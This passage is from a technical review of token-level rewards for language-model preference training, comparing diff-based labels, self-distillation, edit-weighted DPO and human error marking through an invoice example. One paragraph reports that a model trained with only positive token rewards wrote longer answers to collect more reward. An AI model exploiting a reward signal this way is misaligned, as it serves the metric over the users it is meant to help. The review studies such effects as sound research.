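The reward is therefore the share of positive labels minus the share of negative ones. If as many editors replace "fake" after "real or" as introduce it there, the two shares are equal and the reward is zero. The same goes for small words that an alignment flags or keeps by accident. Random labeling errors like these average out as the data grow.

Wrong blame in a cascade is systematic. When the order is for 15 units and the draft begins "12 units at $8", the editor always changes "$96", so n is 1 and the reward is −1. More data only makes the discriminator more confident. A discriminator that ignored the order would do better, because most drafts with "12 units at $8" are for customers who did order 12, and editors leave "$96" alone in those. If 5 in 100 of these drafts have the wrong quantity, the reward is only −0.05.

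Graded rewards worked better than fixed ones in the tests. The fixed version uses the same discriminator but rounds each reward to +1, 0 or −1. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10, the graded version scored 5.04, the fixed version 4.89, ordinary PPO with one reward per response 4.68, and FIGA 4.35. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 picked the graded version's answers over the fixed version's 61% of the time.

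The discriminator matched 81.4% of the labels in a test set, but those labels also came from GPT-4's revisions and a diff. So it predicts the diff well, but the experts' marks on translations showed that predicting the diff isn't the same as finding errors.

The penalties can't be dropped here, although they could be in FIGA. When the researchers kept only the positive rewards, the model wrote longer answers, which earned more of them, and with only penalties it wrote shorter ones. FIGA trains on fixed texts, so its model can't increase its reward by changing the length.

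### Token weights without any diff

Two other methods estimate each token's importance from ordinary preference pairs, without an alignment or a revision. TIS-DPO (2024) compares two versions of a model, one that favours the chosen responses and one that favours the rejected ones. It sets each token's weight in the DPO loss from the ratio of the two versions' probabilities for that token. *TokenRatio* assumes that people's preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model at every token, given the text before it, and derives a loss that recovers those preferences from comparisons of whole responses. In its experiments, this improved chat and summarization models and made training more stable than strong alternatives.

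The idea behind TIS-DPO has some promise for cascades. If one copy of a model is trained on rewritten invoices and another on the originals, both should give "$96" a high probability after "12 units at $8", since both were trained on correct multiplication. The ratio of the two probabilities should therefore stay near 1. The probabilities for "12" should differ when the order is for 15. This would probably take many examples of the same mistake, though, because no single pair shows where its error is. Optimal-transport weighting works within one pair but measures only resemblance.

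### Re-scoring a response after feedback

Since the start of 2026, researchers have used the difference of logarithms directly, under the name self-distillation. The same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher also sees extra information, such as an error message or a correct solution. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) put the user's next message in the teacher's prompt as a "future user message", score the old response again, and train on the difference at each token.

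In one of their examples, a user asks a model to rewrite an email in a formal tone. Including that request in the prompt makes "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" much less likely, so they get strongly negative scores. If the user asks for 27 × 4 instead, the scores stay close to zero throughout the email. This is a useful safeguard because a diff between an email and an unrelated text would flag nearly everything.

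The researchers trained on about 50,000 such exchanges from real conversations. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it improved on all four other measures. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but dropped from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding prompts. The responses in the data came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the method can also be used with logs of another model's responses.

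Only some of these gains come from finding the right tokens. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced the approach, also tested giving every token in a response the average of that response's scores. This still beat GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. Scoring each token separately did better still, and larger models were better at judging their earlier answers in hindsight.

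### When the correction uses different words

A rewrite contains an alternative email to copy, unlike a message such as "make it formal". *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) provides the best evidence on what difference this makes. Kara and Ersoy trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems and gave the teacher either an independently written correct solution or a critique based on the student's own attempt. The critique copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step, and continued from there.

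With the independent solution, almost every token of the attempt got a negative score, even in one attempt that was completely correct. That solution used different notation and phrasing, and the teacher gave its wording higher probability throughout. With the critique, the correct steps got positive scores, and the scores dropped sharply just after the mistake. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) makes the same point about style, that a large gap between teacher and student doesn't necessarily mean the student made an important error.

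The students trained on critiques answered 35.8% of attempts correctly, compared with 30.6% for those trained on independent solutions and 19.7% for those trained with GRPO. In a majority vote over 12 attempts, the students trained on critiques led by 17 problems to 13. But the test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy used those same problems to pick the best training checkpoint.

The researchers also varied how much of the attempt the critique repeated. When the critique quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the teacher copied the error and gave it a positive score. When it called a step correct without repeating it, the correct tokens got negative scores. When an attempt was so poor that the critic replaced it with its own full solution, the scores again resembled those from an independent solution.

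That last case is very close to a heavy rewrite. If an editor has reworded most of a text, a teacher that sees the rewrite will probably assign higher probability to the editor's phrasing everywhere, and the scores will repeat the diff's false flags in a softer form. Light edits are safer because they repeat the sound text up to the first change, which is the form that worked best.

Even a light edit can cause this method to fail when one error affects later figures. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the copying happens because language models are known to make a token more likely if it followed the same phrase earlier in the prompt. The two invoices have nearly identical wording around their figures. When the model reaches the subtotal in the original, the matching line in the rewrite continues with "$120", which lowers the probability of "$96" although it is correct. One could instead give the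 teacher only a note saying that the customer ordered 15 units, so that it has no other subtotal to copy.

### Tests against marked errors

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, compared such scores with errors that other models had marked in wrong solutions. For each solution they took the tokens just after the first marked error and measured how far the teacher's extra information lowered their probability, compared with similar stretches of sound text in the same solution. The results for Qwen3-1.7B are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the score pushes against the faulty reasoning:

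| Extra information for the teacher | Logic puzzles | Easier maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Showing the teacher a correct solution hardly helps it detect the error, and averaging the teacher's scores over a whole attempt doesn't reliably separate right attempts from wrong ones. A written critique works much better, although the critic saw only the same correct solution. The result was similar on errors marked by people. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error requires comparing the two texts step by step, which a model does when it writes a critique but not when it only computes probabilities.

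If anything, these measurements suggest that the method penalizes the consequences of a mistake, because the tokens that lose probability come after the error. Part of that probability goes to words like "Wait" and "But". In the logic puzzles, such a word was the teacher's most probable token at 23.9% of the more informative tokens after an error, compared with 7.7% elsewhere. So the teacher's probabilities favor stopping to correct the error. That suits a chain of reasoning, where a model can write "Wait, the order was for 15" before it calculates the subtotal, but an invoice or a clinical note shouldn't contain such a remark.

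*Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) starts from a cleaner definition of blame, in which a step's credit is how much it changes the chance that the response will turn out right. Suppose that chance is 60% before the quantity, falls to 2% after "12", and is still 2% after "$96". Then "12" gets a credit of −0.58 and "$96" gets zero, which is right because "$96" was calculated correctly from the wrong quantity. But the definition is too lenient about a second error. If the model had miscalculated the subtotal as $98, that mistake would also get nearly zero, because the invoice was already almost certain to fail. Estimating these chances also takes many continuations and a way to check each result, which exists for arithmetic but rarely for a doctor's summary.

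The paper says that a teacher's scores depart from this ideal because of errors of judgement and differences in preference. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) also questions whether disagreement between teacher and student is a good guide, at least at tokens where the teacher is unsure. *AVSD* (2026) looks at the 20 tokens with the strongest scores in each wrong answer and finds that a teacher with one source of extra information often raises their probability. It counts every such increase as a mistake, but a wrong answer contains many correct tokens, and raising the probability of "$96" would be reasonable.

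### Asking a model to name the bad words

If models find errors better by writing critiques than by scoring text, one could skip the probabilities and ask a model which words matter. Guo and colleagues did this in 2023 by asking ChatGPT to rate how much each token of the rewrite affected its quality. They used the ratings as weights and did not penalize the original.

| How FIGA chose the tokens to reward | Average of seven tests |
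|---|---|
| (starting model) | 31.7 |
| ChatGPT's ratings as weights | 31.4 |
| Any token that ChatGPT rated above or below zero | 31.6 |
| Words that don't occur anywhere in the original | 32.7 |
| Edit distance | 34.2 |

Using ChatGPT to choose which words to reward worked less well than checking which words were new. The first of the two ChatGPT versions was at a disadvantage because it also gave a weight of 0.3 to tokens that ChatGPT hadn't mentioned, and rewarding unchanged words lowered FIGA's score in another run. The second version didn't have this disadvantage and still did worse. But the experiment tested only which new words to reward. Guo and colleagues never asked ChatGPT which of the old words were wrong, and identifying those is the harder problem in a heavy rewrite.

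Newer models do reasonably well when asked to locate errors. When Maniparambil and colleagues asked models to list errors with quotations, GPT-5.2 pointed to a place within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of wrong solutions, depending on the task, compared with 22% to 27% for Qwen3-8B and 18% to 21% for Qwen3-1.7B. However, the models had instructions to list too many errors rather than too few, and the figures don't show how much correct text they also flagged. GPT-5.2 also had an advantage because it was one of the two judges that had approved the error marks.

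Such a list could be combined with a diff. A training program could penalize a token flagged by the diff only if a strong model, shown both texts, also identifies it as an error in its original context. Words that the editor kept would then go unpenalized even if the model listed them as errors, and "$96" might also go unpenalized if the model did not list it.

### Correcting one token and continuing

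Another way to test for a cascade is to fix the first error and see what else changes. In *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with faulty corrections from a grammar model. They call the first token of each edit the pivot token.

Suppose the model writes "she don't likes cats" where the right answer is "she doesn't like cats". Replacing only the pivot gives "she doesn't likes cats", which is still wrong. If the model instead writes the rest again after "doesn't", it will probably produce "like" without help. On two test sets, regenerating the text in this way scored 6.7 and 5.2 points higher than replacing the pivot alone. (The measure is F0.5, which combines the share of a system's changes that are right with the share of errors it fixes, and gives more weight to the first.)

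This suggests that many later errors in an edit depend on its first token. The size of the effect is less certain, because regenerating gives the model a second try at everything after the pivot. A fairer comparison would also regenerate the text after the uncorrected pivot. The test also doesn't show that the later words were correct in their original context. In "She don't likes", for example, "likes" is wrong after either "don't" or "doesn't".

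Liang and colleagues built the idea into DPO by multiplying each token's log-probability by a weight. With Llama 2 7B, the best weights were 8 for a pivot, 4 for the other tokens in an edit and 1 for everything else. They also required a minimum gap between the chosen and rejected sentences. Plain DPO scored an F0.5 of 67.4 and 72.6 on the two English tests, and together these changes raised the scores to 69.0 and 74.8. The extra weight on pivots accounted for only 0.6 and 0.4 points of those gains.

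Grammar correction is an easy case because an edit usually covers a few neighbouring words, so its first token is a good guess at the cause and the consequences come right after it. In the invoice, however, the quantity, subtotal, tax and total are four separate edits of one token each. All four would count as pivots, so three correct figures would get the highest weight.

The test carries over better than the weights. One could change "12" to "15" in the draft, let the model write the rest, and check whether it produces $120, $12 and $132. If it does, the editor's later changes were probably consequences of the first. That doesn't show that the old figures were right for the old text, because the model would also write $120 if the draft had said $98. So one would also check that the old figure was likely after the old text, which "$96" is and "$98" is not. Paraphrase would make the comparison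 harder, since the model may word the same content differently from the editor, and in a long rewrite one would first have to guess which change to try.

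## Can the data be collected so that edits stay small?

Matching by meaning and scoring with probabilities are both attempts to repair labels after an editor has rewritten the text. Another option is to collect cleaner labels from the start by asking people for either smaller edits or something other than a finished rewrite.

### An edit in place of a second answer

A standard preference pair contains two separate answers, which may differ in dozens of ways that have nothing to do with quality. Xu and colleagues kept only the worse answer of each pair and had Claude 2 improve it with as few changes as possible. In their answer about the Earth's crust, for example, Claude 2 replaced iron with aluminum. The improved answer took the place of the original better one, so they trained on the same amount of data as the standard method.

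They then trained a reward model that gives each token its own reward and scores a response by the average. Let T_e be the number of tokens in the edited response and T_o the number in the original. The edited response's score minus the original's is

(1/T_e − 1/T_o) × (total reward of kept tokens) + (total reward of new tokens) / T_e − (total reward of flagged tokens) / T_o

This formula assumes that a kept token has the same reward in both texts. If the texts are also equally long, the first term is zero and only the changed tokens affect the loss. Training then raises the rewards of the new tokens and lowers those of the flagged tokens, including any that weren't wrong.

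Neither assumption holds exactly. The reward model reads the text before each token, so a kept word that follows an edit can get different rewards in the two versions. The versions also differ in length. In the iron example, the editor turned 49 words into 58, keeping 41. If those 41 had an average reward of 1, the first term would be −0.13. With that term in the loss, training could make the longer version score higher by lowering the rewards of words the editor left alone. Dropping the term prevents this, but the loss then no longer matches the model's score for a whole response. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that their way of assigning rewards works.

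They tested it on LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, with Claude judging its answers against those of an older OpenAI model:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 46.5% |
| PPO with edited pairs, one reward per response | 51.2% |
| PPO with edited pairs, one reward per token | 51.6% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points either way. The edited data account for 4.7 of the 5.1 points gained, and the 0.4 points from token-level rewards could easily be chance. So the small edits helped even when training used them only as evidence that one whole text was better than another. With token-level rewards, though, PPO reached its best performance in two hours instead of four.

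The 4.7-point figure may be too high. Xu and colleagues took the result for standard PPO from an earlier paper, so other differences between the experiments could have affected the comparison. Claude models edited the data and also judged the answers, which might favour a model trained on Claude's wording.

### Bringing a distant reference closer

Sometimes a good answer already exists, but its author never saw the model's draft, so a diff between the two flags nearly everything. Guo and colleagues built FIGA's training data by having ChatGPT write a version between the two. They selected Alpaca-7b answers that a reward model scored below 1, where the existing reference answer scored above 3 and at least 3.5 points higher. ChatGPT classified the main problem with each answer as missing detail, inaccuracy, poor structure or something else, such as harmful content. It was then given a prompt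 specific to that problem, with instructions to revise the answer towards the reference with as few changes as possible.

| Text | Average reward score | Average edit operations from Alpaca's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca's answer | −1.07 | – |
| ChatGPT's revision | 1.78 | 39.38 |
| Reference | 3.94 | 75.69 |

ChatGPT's revision needed 52% as many edits as the reference and achieved 57% of the improvement in score. By this measure, the improvement was roughly proportional to the number of edits, so ChatGPT did not get most of it from a few well-chosen edits.

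FIGA's ablation showed that the revisions were still better to train on than the references. Training on the references scored 3.8 points lower on average, and more than half of that gap came from TruthfulQA, where the score was 26.7 instead of 42.0. Guo and colleagues explain that a revision keeps much of the model's own style, so the model has less to relearn. Ordinary fine-tuning, which they describe as training on the references, averaged 31.1, the same as FIGA with the references. Ordinary fine-tuning has no penalties, so wrong penalties are probably not the only reason the references did worse.

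Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same idea for DPO. Their method, BMC, has GPT-4 edit the rejected answer with the chosen one as a guide, and the result takes the place of the chosen answer. The second row of this table uses the new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, which isolates the effect of the data:

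| Training | Question answering | Maths | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| DPO on the edited pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| Full BMC, with extra weight on changed tokens | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 20.8 |

The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length. The correction matters here because training on the edited pairs made Llama 3's answers about a quarter shorter but barely changed its uncorrected win rate, which slipped from 14.8% to 14.4%.

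BMC's edits are smaller than the difference between two separate answers, but they are still large. Jiang and colleagues sorted 60,000 general-purpose pairs into six groups by edit distance, on a scale where 1 means completely different. Editing reduced the distance from 0.57 to 0.45 in the closest group and from 0.76 to 0.61 in the fourth. After editing, a diff would flag around half the text.

They also trained a model on each group separately. With the original pairs, plain DPO had its highest win rate, 10.5%, in the third group, at a distance of 0.73. The win rate was lower for the closest pairs (7.7%) and the most distant (7.9%). These results are consistent with DPO having trouble both with near-identical texts and with texts that differ in many irrelevant ways, although the groups may also differ in the kinds of question they contain.

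With Llama 3, full BMC's win rate was 22.4% when GPT-4 improved the rejected answer using the chosen answer as a guide. The win rate was 19.8% without that guide, and 18.9% when GPT-4 made the chosen answer worse instead. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a model trained to write well struggles to imitate a weaker model's mistakes.

For each changed token, the full method adds an extra weight of 1/p to the normal weight of 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The extra weight is capped at about 3. Jiang and colleagues chose this for rejected text because the first token of a bad passage usually has a low probability, while later ones follow from it and have high probabilities. In the invoice, if "12" has a probability of 0.6 and "$96" has 0.98, their total weights are about 2.7 and 2.0. The correct subtotal counts for less than the wrong quantity but still about twice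 as much as a word the editor kept.

In the same tests, FIGA averaged 55.8 on question answering and 44.6 on maths, below the 59.0 and 47.6 of the fine-tuned model it started from.

### Do current models make small edits when asked?

All this depends on an editor that changes only what it has to. *When Models Edit Too Much* tests this for code with a known minimal repair. Its main measure is

excess = d(model's repair, faulty code) − d(minimal repair, faulty code)

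where d is the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer text. In one test, changing a single line was enough to pass all five checks. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

The researchers tested 50 combinations of models and reasoning settings with a plain request to fix the code, then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The added instruction reduced excess editing in all 50, from 0.195 to 0.131 on average, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Excess editing by GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 already made small edits, and its score barely changed.

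Asking removes only about a third of the excess. An excess of 0.131 means about 13 needless token edits in a 100-token function, although half of the faults required changing just one token. Neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably made the repairs smaller. Among 530 repairs with a large excess, 64% added checks or fallbacks that the task didn't need, and 63% solved the problem again instead of patching the existing code.

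Training can make a model keep its edits small more reliably. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, using a reward for working repairs minus a penalty for excess editing. On types of fault it hadn't seen in training, the model fixed 78% with an average excess of 0.050. After ordinary fine-tuning on minimal repairs, it fixed only 46% of these new faults. A team that needs many light corrections could therefore train a dedicated editor, as RLMEC's developers did for maths solutions, though reinforcement learning requires a way to check each correction.

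The closest evidence for prose is *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026), which tested seven models on correcting English learners' grammar. All seven overcorrected when given a plain prompt. With instructions to make minimal edits and not paraphrase, the share of Claude Opus 4.6's changes that matched the annotators' corrections rose from 58% to 70%, but the share of the annotators' corrections that it made fell from 51% to 31%. The other models also became more precise and missed more errors. Missed errors do more harm with SALT, which rewards kept words, than with FIGA, which ignored kept words in its main experiments.

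Better prompts reduced the trade-off between needless changes and missed errors. Karpo and Chernodub added a list of 25 kinds of grammatical error and some worked examples to the prompt, submitted several sentences at once, and then refined the prompt over many rounds. On a standard test, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.3, compared with 78.7 for the best single model fine-tuned for the task. Larger batches made the models edit less. Gemini left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 together. But grammar has a fairly complete list of possible errors, and no such list exists for the ways an answer can be unhelpful or a summary poorly organized.

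Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, wrote a stricter prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It tells Gemini not to answer the user's question and to make only the changes that a written critique calls for. If the critique identifies a factual error, Gemini may replace only that piece of information. This was meant to test the critiques without letting Gemini improve the text on its own. With their best critiques, the procedure scored 87.2% on a programming test, compared with 86.0% for picking the best of eight unedited responses. These scores don't show how often Gemini followed the prompt.

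Under such a rule, the "12" on the invoice would become "15" and the subtotal would stay at $96. The diff would then show only the real mistake, but the new subtotal would be wrong, and a model trained to imitate the edited invoice would learn bad arithmetic.

Saving two versions of each edit could keep the benefit of a full rewrite without penalizing words that were changed only for consistency. The editor would first correct only the errors that caused other errors, save the text, and then make the rest consistent. Training would penalize the words replaced in the first version and teach the model to imitate the second. The editor would have to decide which errors caused others, which may be hard in a long text, and none of these studies has tested this method.

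### Recording the changes as people make them

Yao and colleagues' editing tool didn't log every change. Such a log would help with two of the earlier problems. It would show a moved sentence as a cut and a paste, and a doctor deleting the false "no" from "Patient reports no chest pain", a word that the diff with the fewest edits marks as unchanged.

The order of changes also gives a weak hint about causes. An editor who corrects a quantity and then each total below it is probably fixing errors that the wrong quantity caused. But another editor might notice a wrong total first and trace it back to the quantity, so the changes would appear in the opposite order. If an editor deletes a whole paragraph and types a new one, the log flags every word of the old paragraph. This avoids chance matches between the old and new text but doesn't show which words were wrong.

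Keystroke logs are also noisy, because people mistype and change their minds. Even *Reviser* (2026), a language model that writes and revises by moving a cursor, retypes the same token after 6% of its deletions. A training program would need to combine keystrokes into finished changes before treating any deletion as evidence that the deleted text was wrong.

### Marking errors without correcting them

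In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) studied whether people could mark the wrong words instead of rewriting the translation. Ten native German speakers, eight of them studying translation or interpreting, worked on machine translations of English TED talks. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked errors in another 100, and chose either method for each of 100 more. The researchers logged clicks, keystrokes and time, but only to measure effort.

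Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors and needed 42 more clicks and keystrokes. People also changed more than twice as many words as they marked. They left 26% of sentences untouched when marking, but only 0.3% when correcting. For "It was a thick forest", the machine translation used a German word for "thick" that suits a fat book better than a dense forest. The corrector fixed that word but also replaced "it was" with a longer phrase, so a diff flags a verb that was already correct. Separate judgements of translated words have revealed the same over-editing, and this comparison shows it within one group of people.

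The markings were less consistent than the corrections. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between different people was 0.20 for markings and 0.54 for corrections. When the same person saw a sentence again, agreement was 0.52 for markings and 0.82 for corrections. However, these figures compare only how much of each sentence people marked or changed, not whether they chose the same words.

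Kreutzer and colleagues then fine-tuned a translation model on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. For corrections, they raised the probability of the corrected text. For markings, they multiplied the log-probability of each unmarked word by +0.5 and that of each marked word by −0.5. The penalty on marked words has the same form as FIGA's with β at 0.5. The scores compare the model's translations with independent references. Lower is better for TER and higher for the other two.

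| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All markings | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Words marked at random | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| Corrections reduced to one number per sentence | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |

Markings matched corrections on two of the three measures. Making all the markings takes about as much work as making a fifth of the corrections, and the markings did as well as or better than that fifth on every measure. Human raters saw a somewhat larger difference between the two full datasets, preferring the new translation to the old one in 49% of cases after training on corrections and 43% after training on markings.

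The last two rows weaken this evidence for word-level labels. Random marks also improved the model, so part of the gain doesn't depend on finding errors. And the model did no worse when each correction was reduced to the share of words changed, without showing which ones. Kreutzer and colleagues used an older kind of translation model and little data, so word labels might matter more in other settings.

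Marking avoids paraphrase because nobody has to supply new words, but it doesn't automatically deal with a cascade. Participants were told to mark the incorrect words, so someone checking an invoice for 15 units would reasonably mark the quantity and every total that follows from it. To keep "$96" unmarked, participants would have to be told to mark a word only if it would still be wrong if everything before it were true.

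The bigger limitation is that people can mark only words that are there. One translation left out "ordinarily", and there was no word to click on. A word in the wrong place has the same problem, and the participants asked for a way to mark gaps and passages that needed reordering. Here is what each method records when a response needs more than a few new words:

| Method | Two sentences in the wrong order | A missing sentence | One wrong premise |
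|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit, final text only | a deletion and an insertion, or nothing if the editor leaves the order alone | an insertion | the premise and everything that depends on it |
| Strict edit-only rule | nothing, unless the critique asks for a move | an insertion, if the critique asks for it | the premise alone, in a text that contradicts itself |
| Log of a free rewrite | a move | an insertion | every change, without its cause |
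| Error markings | nothing | nothing | the premise alone, if the instructions say so |

People seem to adapt to these limits when they can. When participants could choose, they marked 62% of sentences and corrected the rest. Their most common explanation was that they corrected a sentence when words were missing or in the wrong order, and marked it when a word was wrong.

An editor could also do both, marking the errors first and then rewriting freely. The marks would determine which old words to penalize, and the rewrite would supply the missing content and the better order. If marking takes a fifth as long as correcting, it would add about 20% to the editor's time, and perhaps less because the editor has to read the draft anyway.
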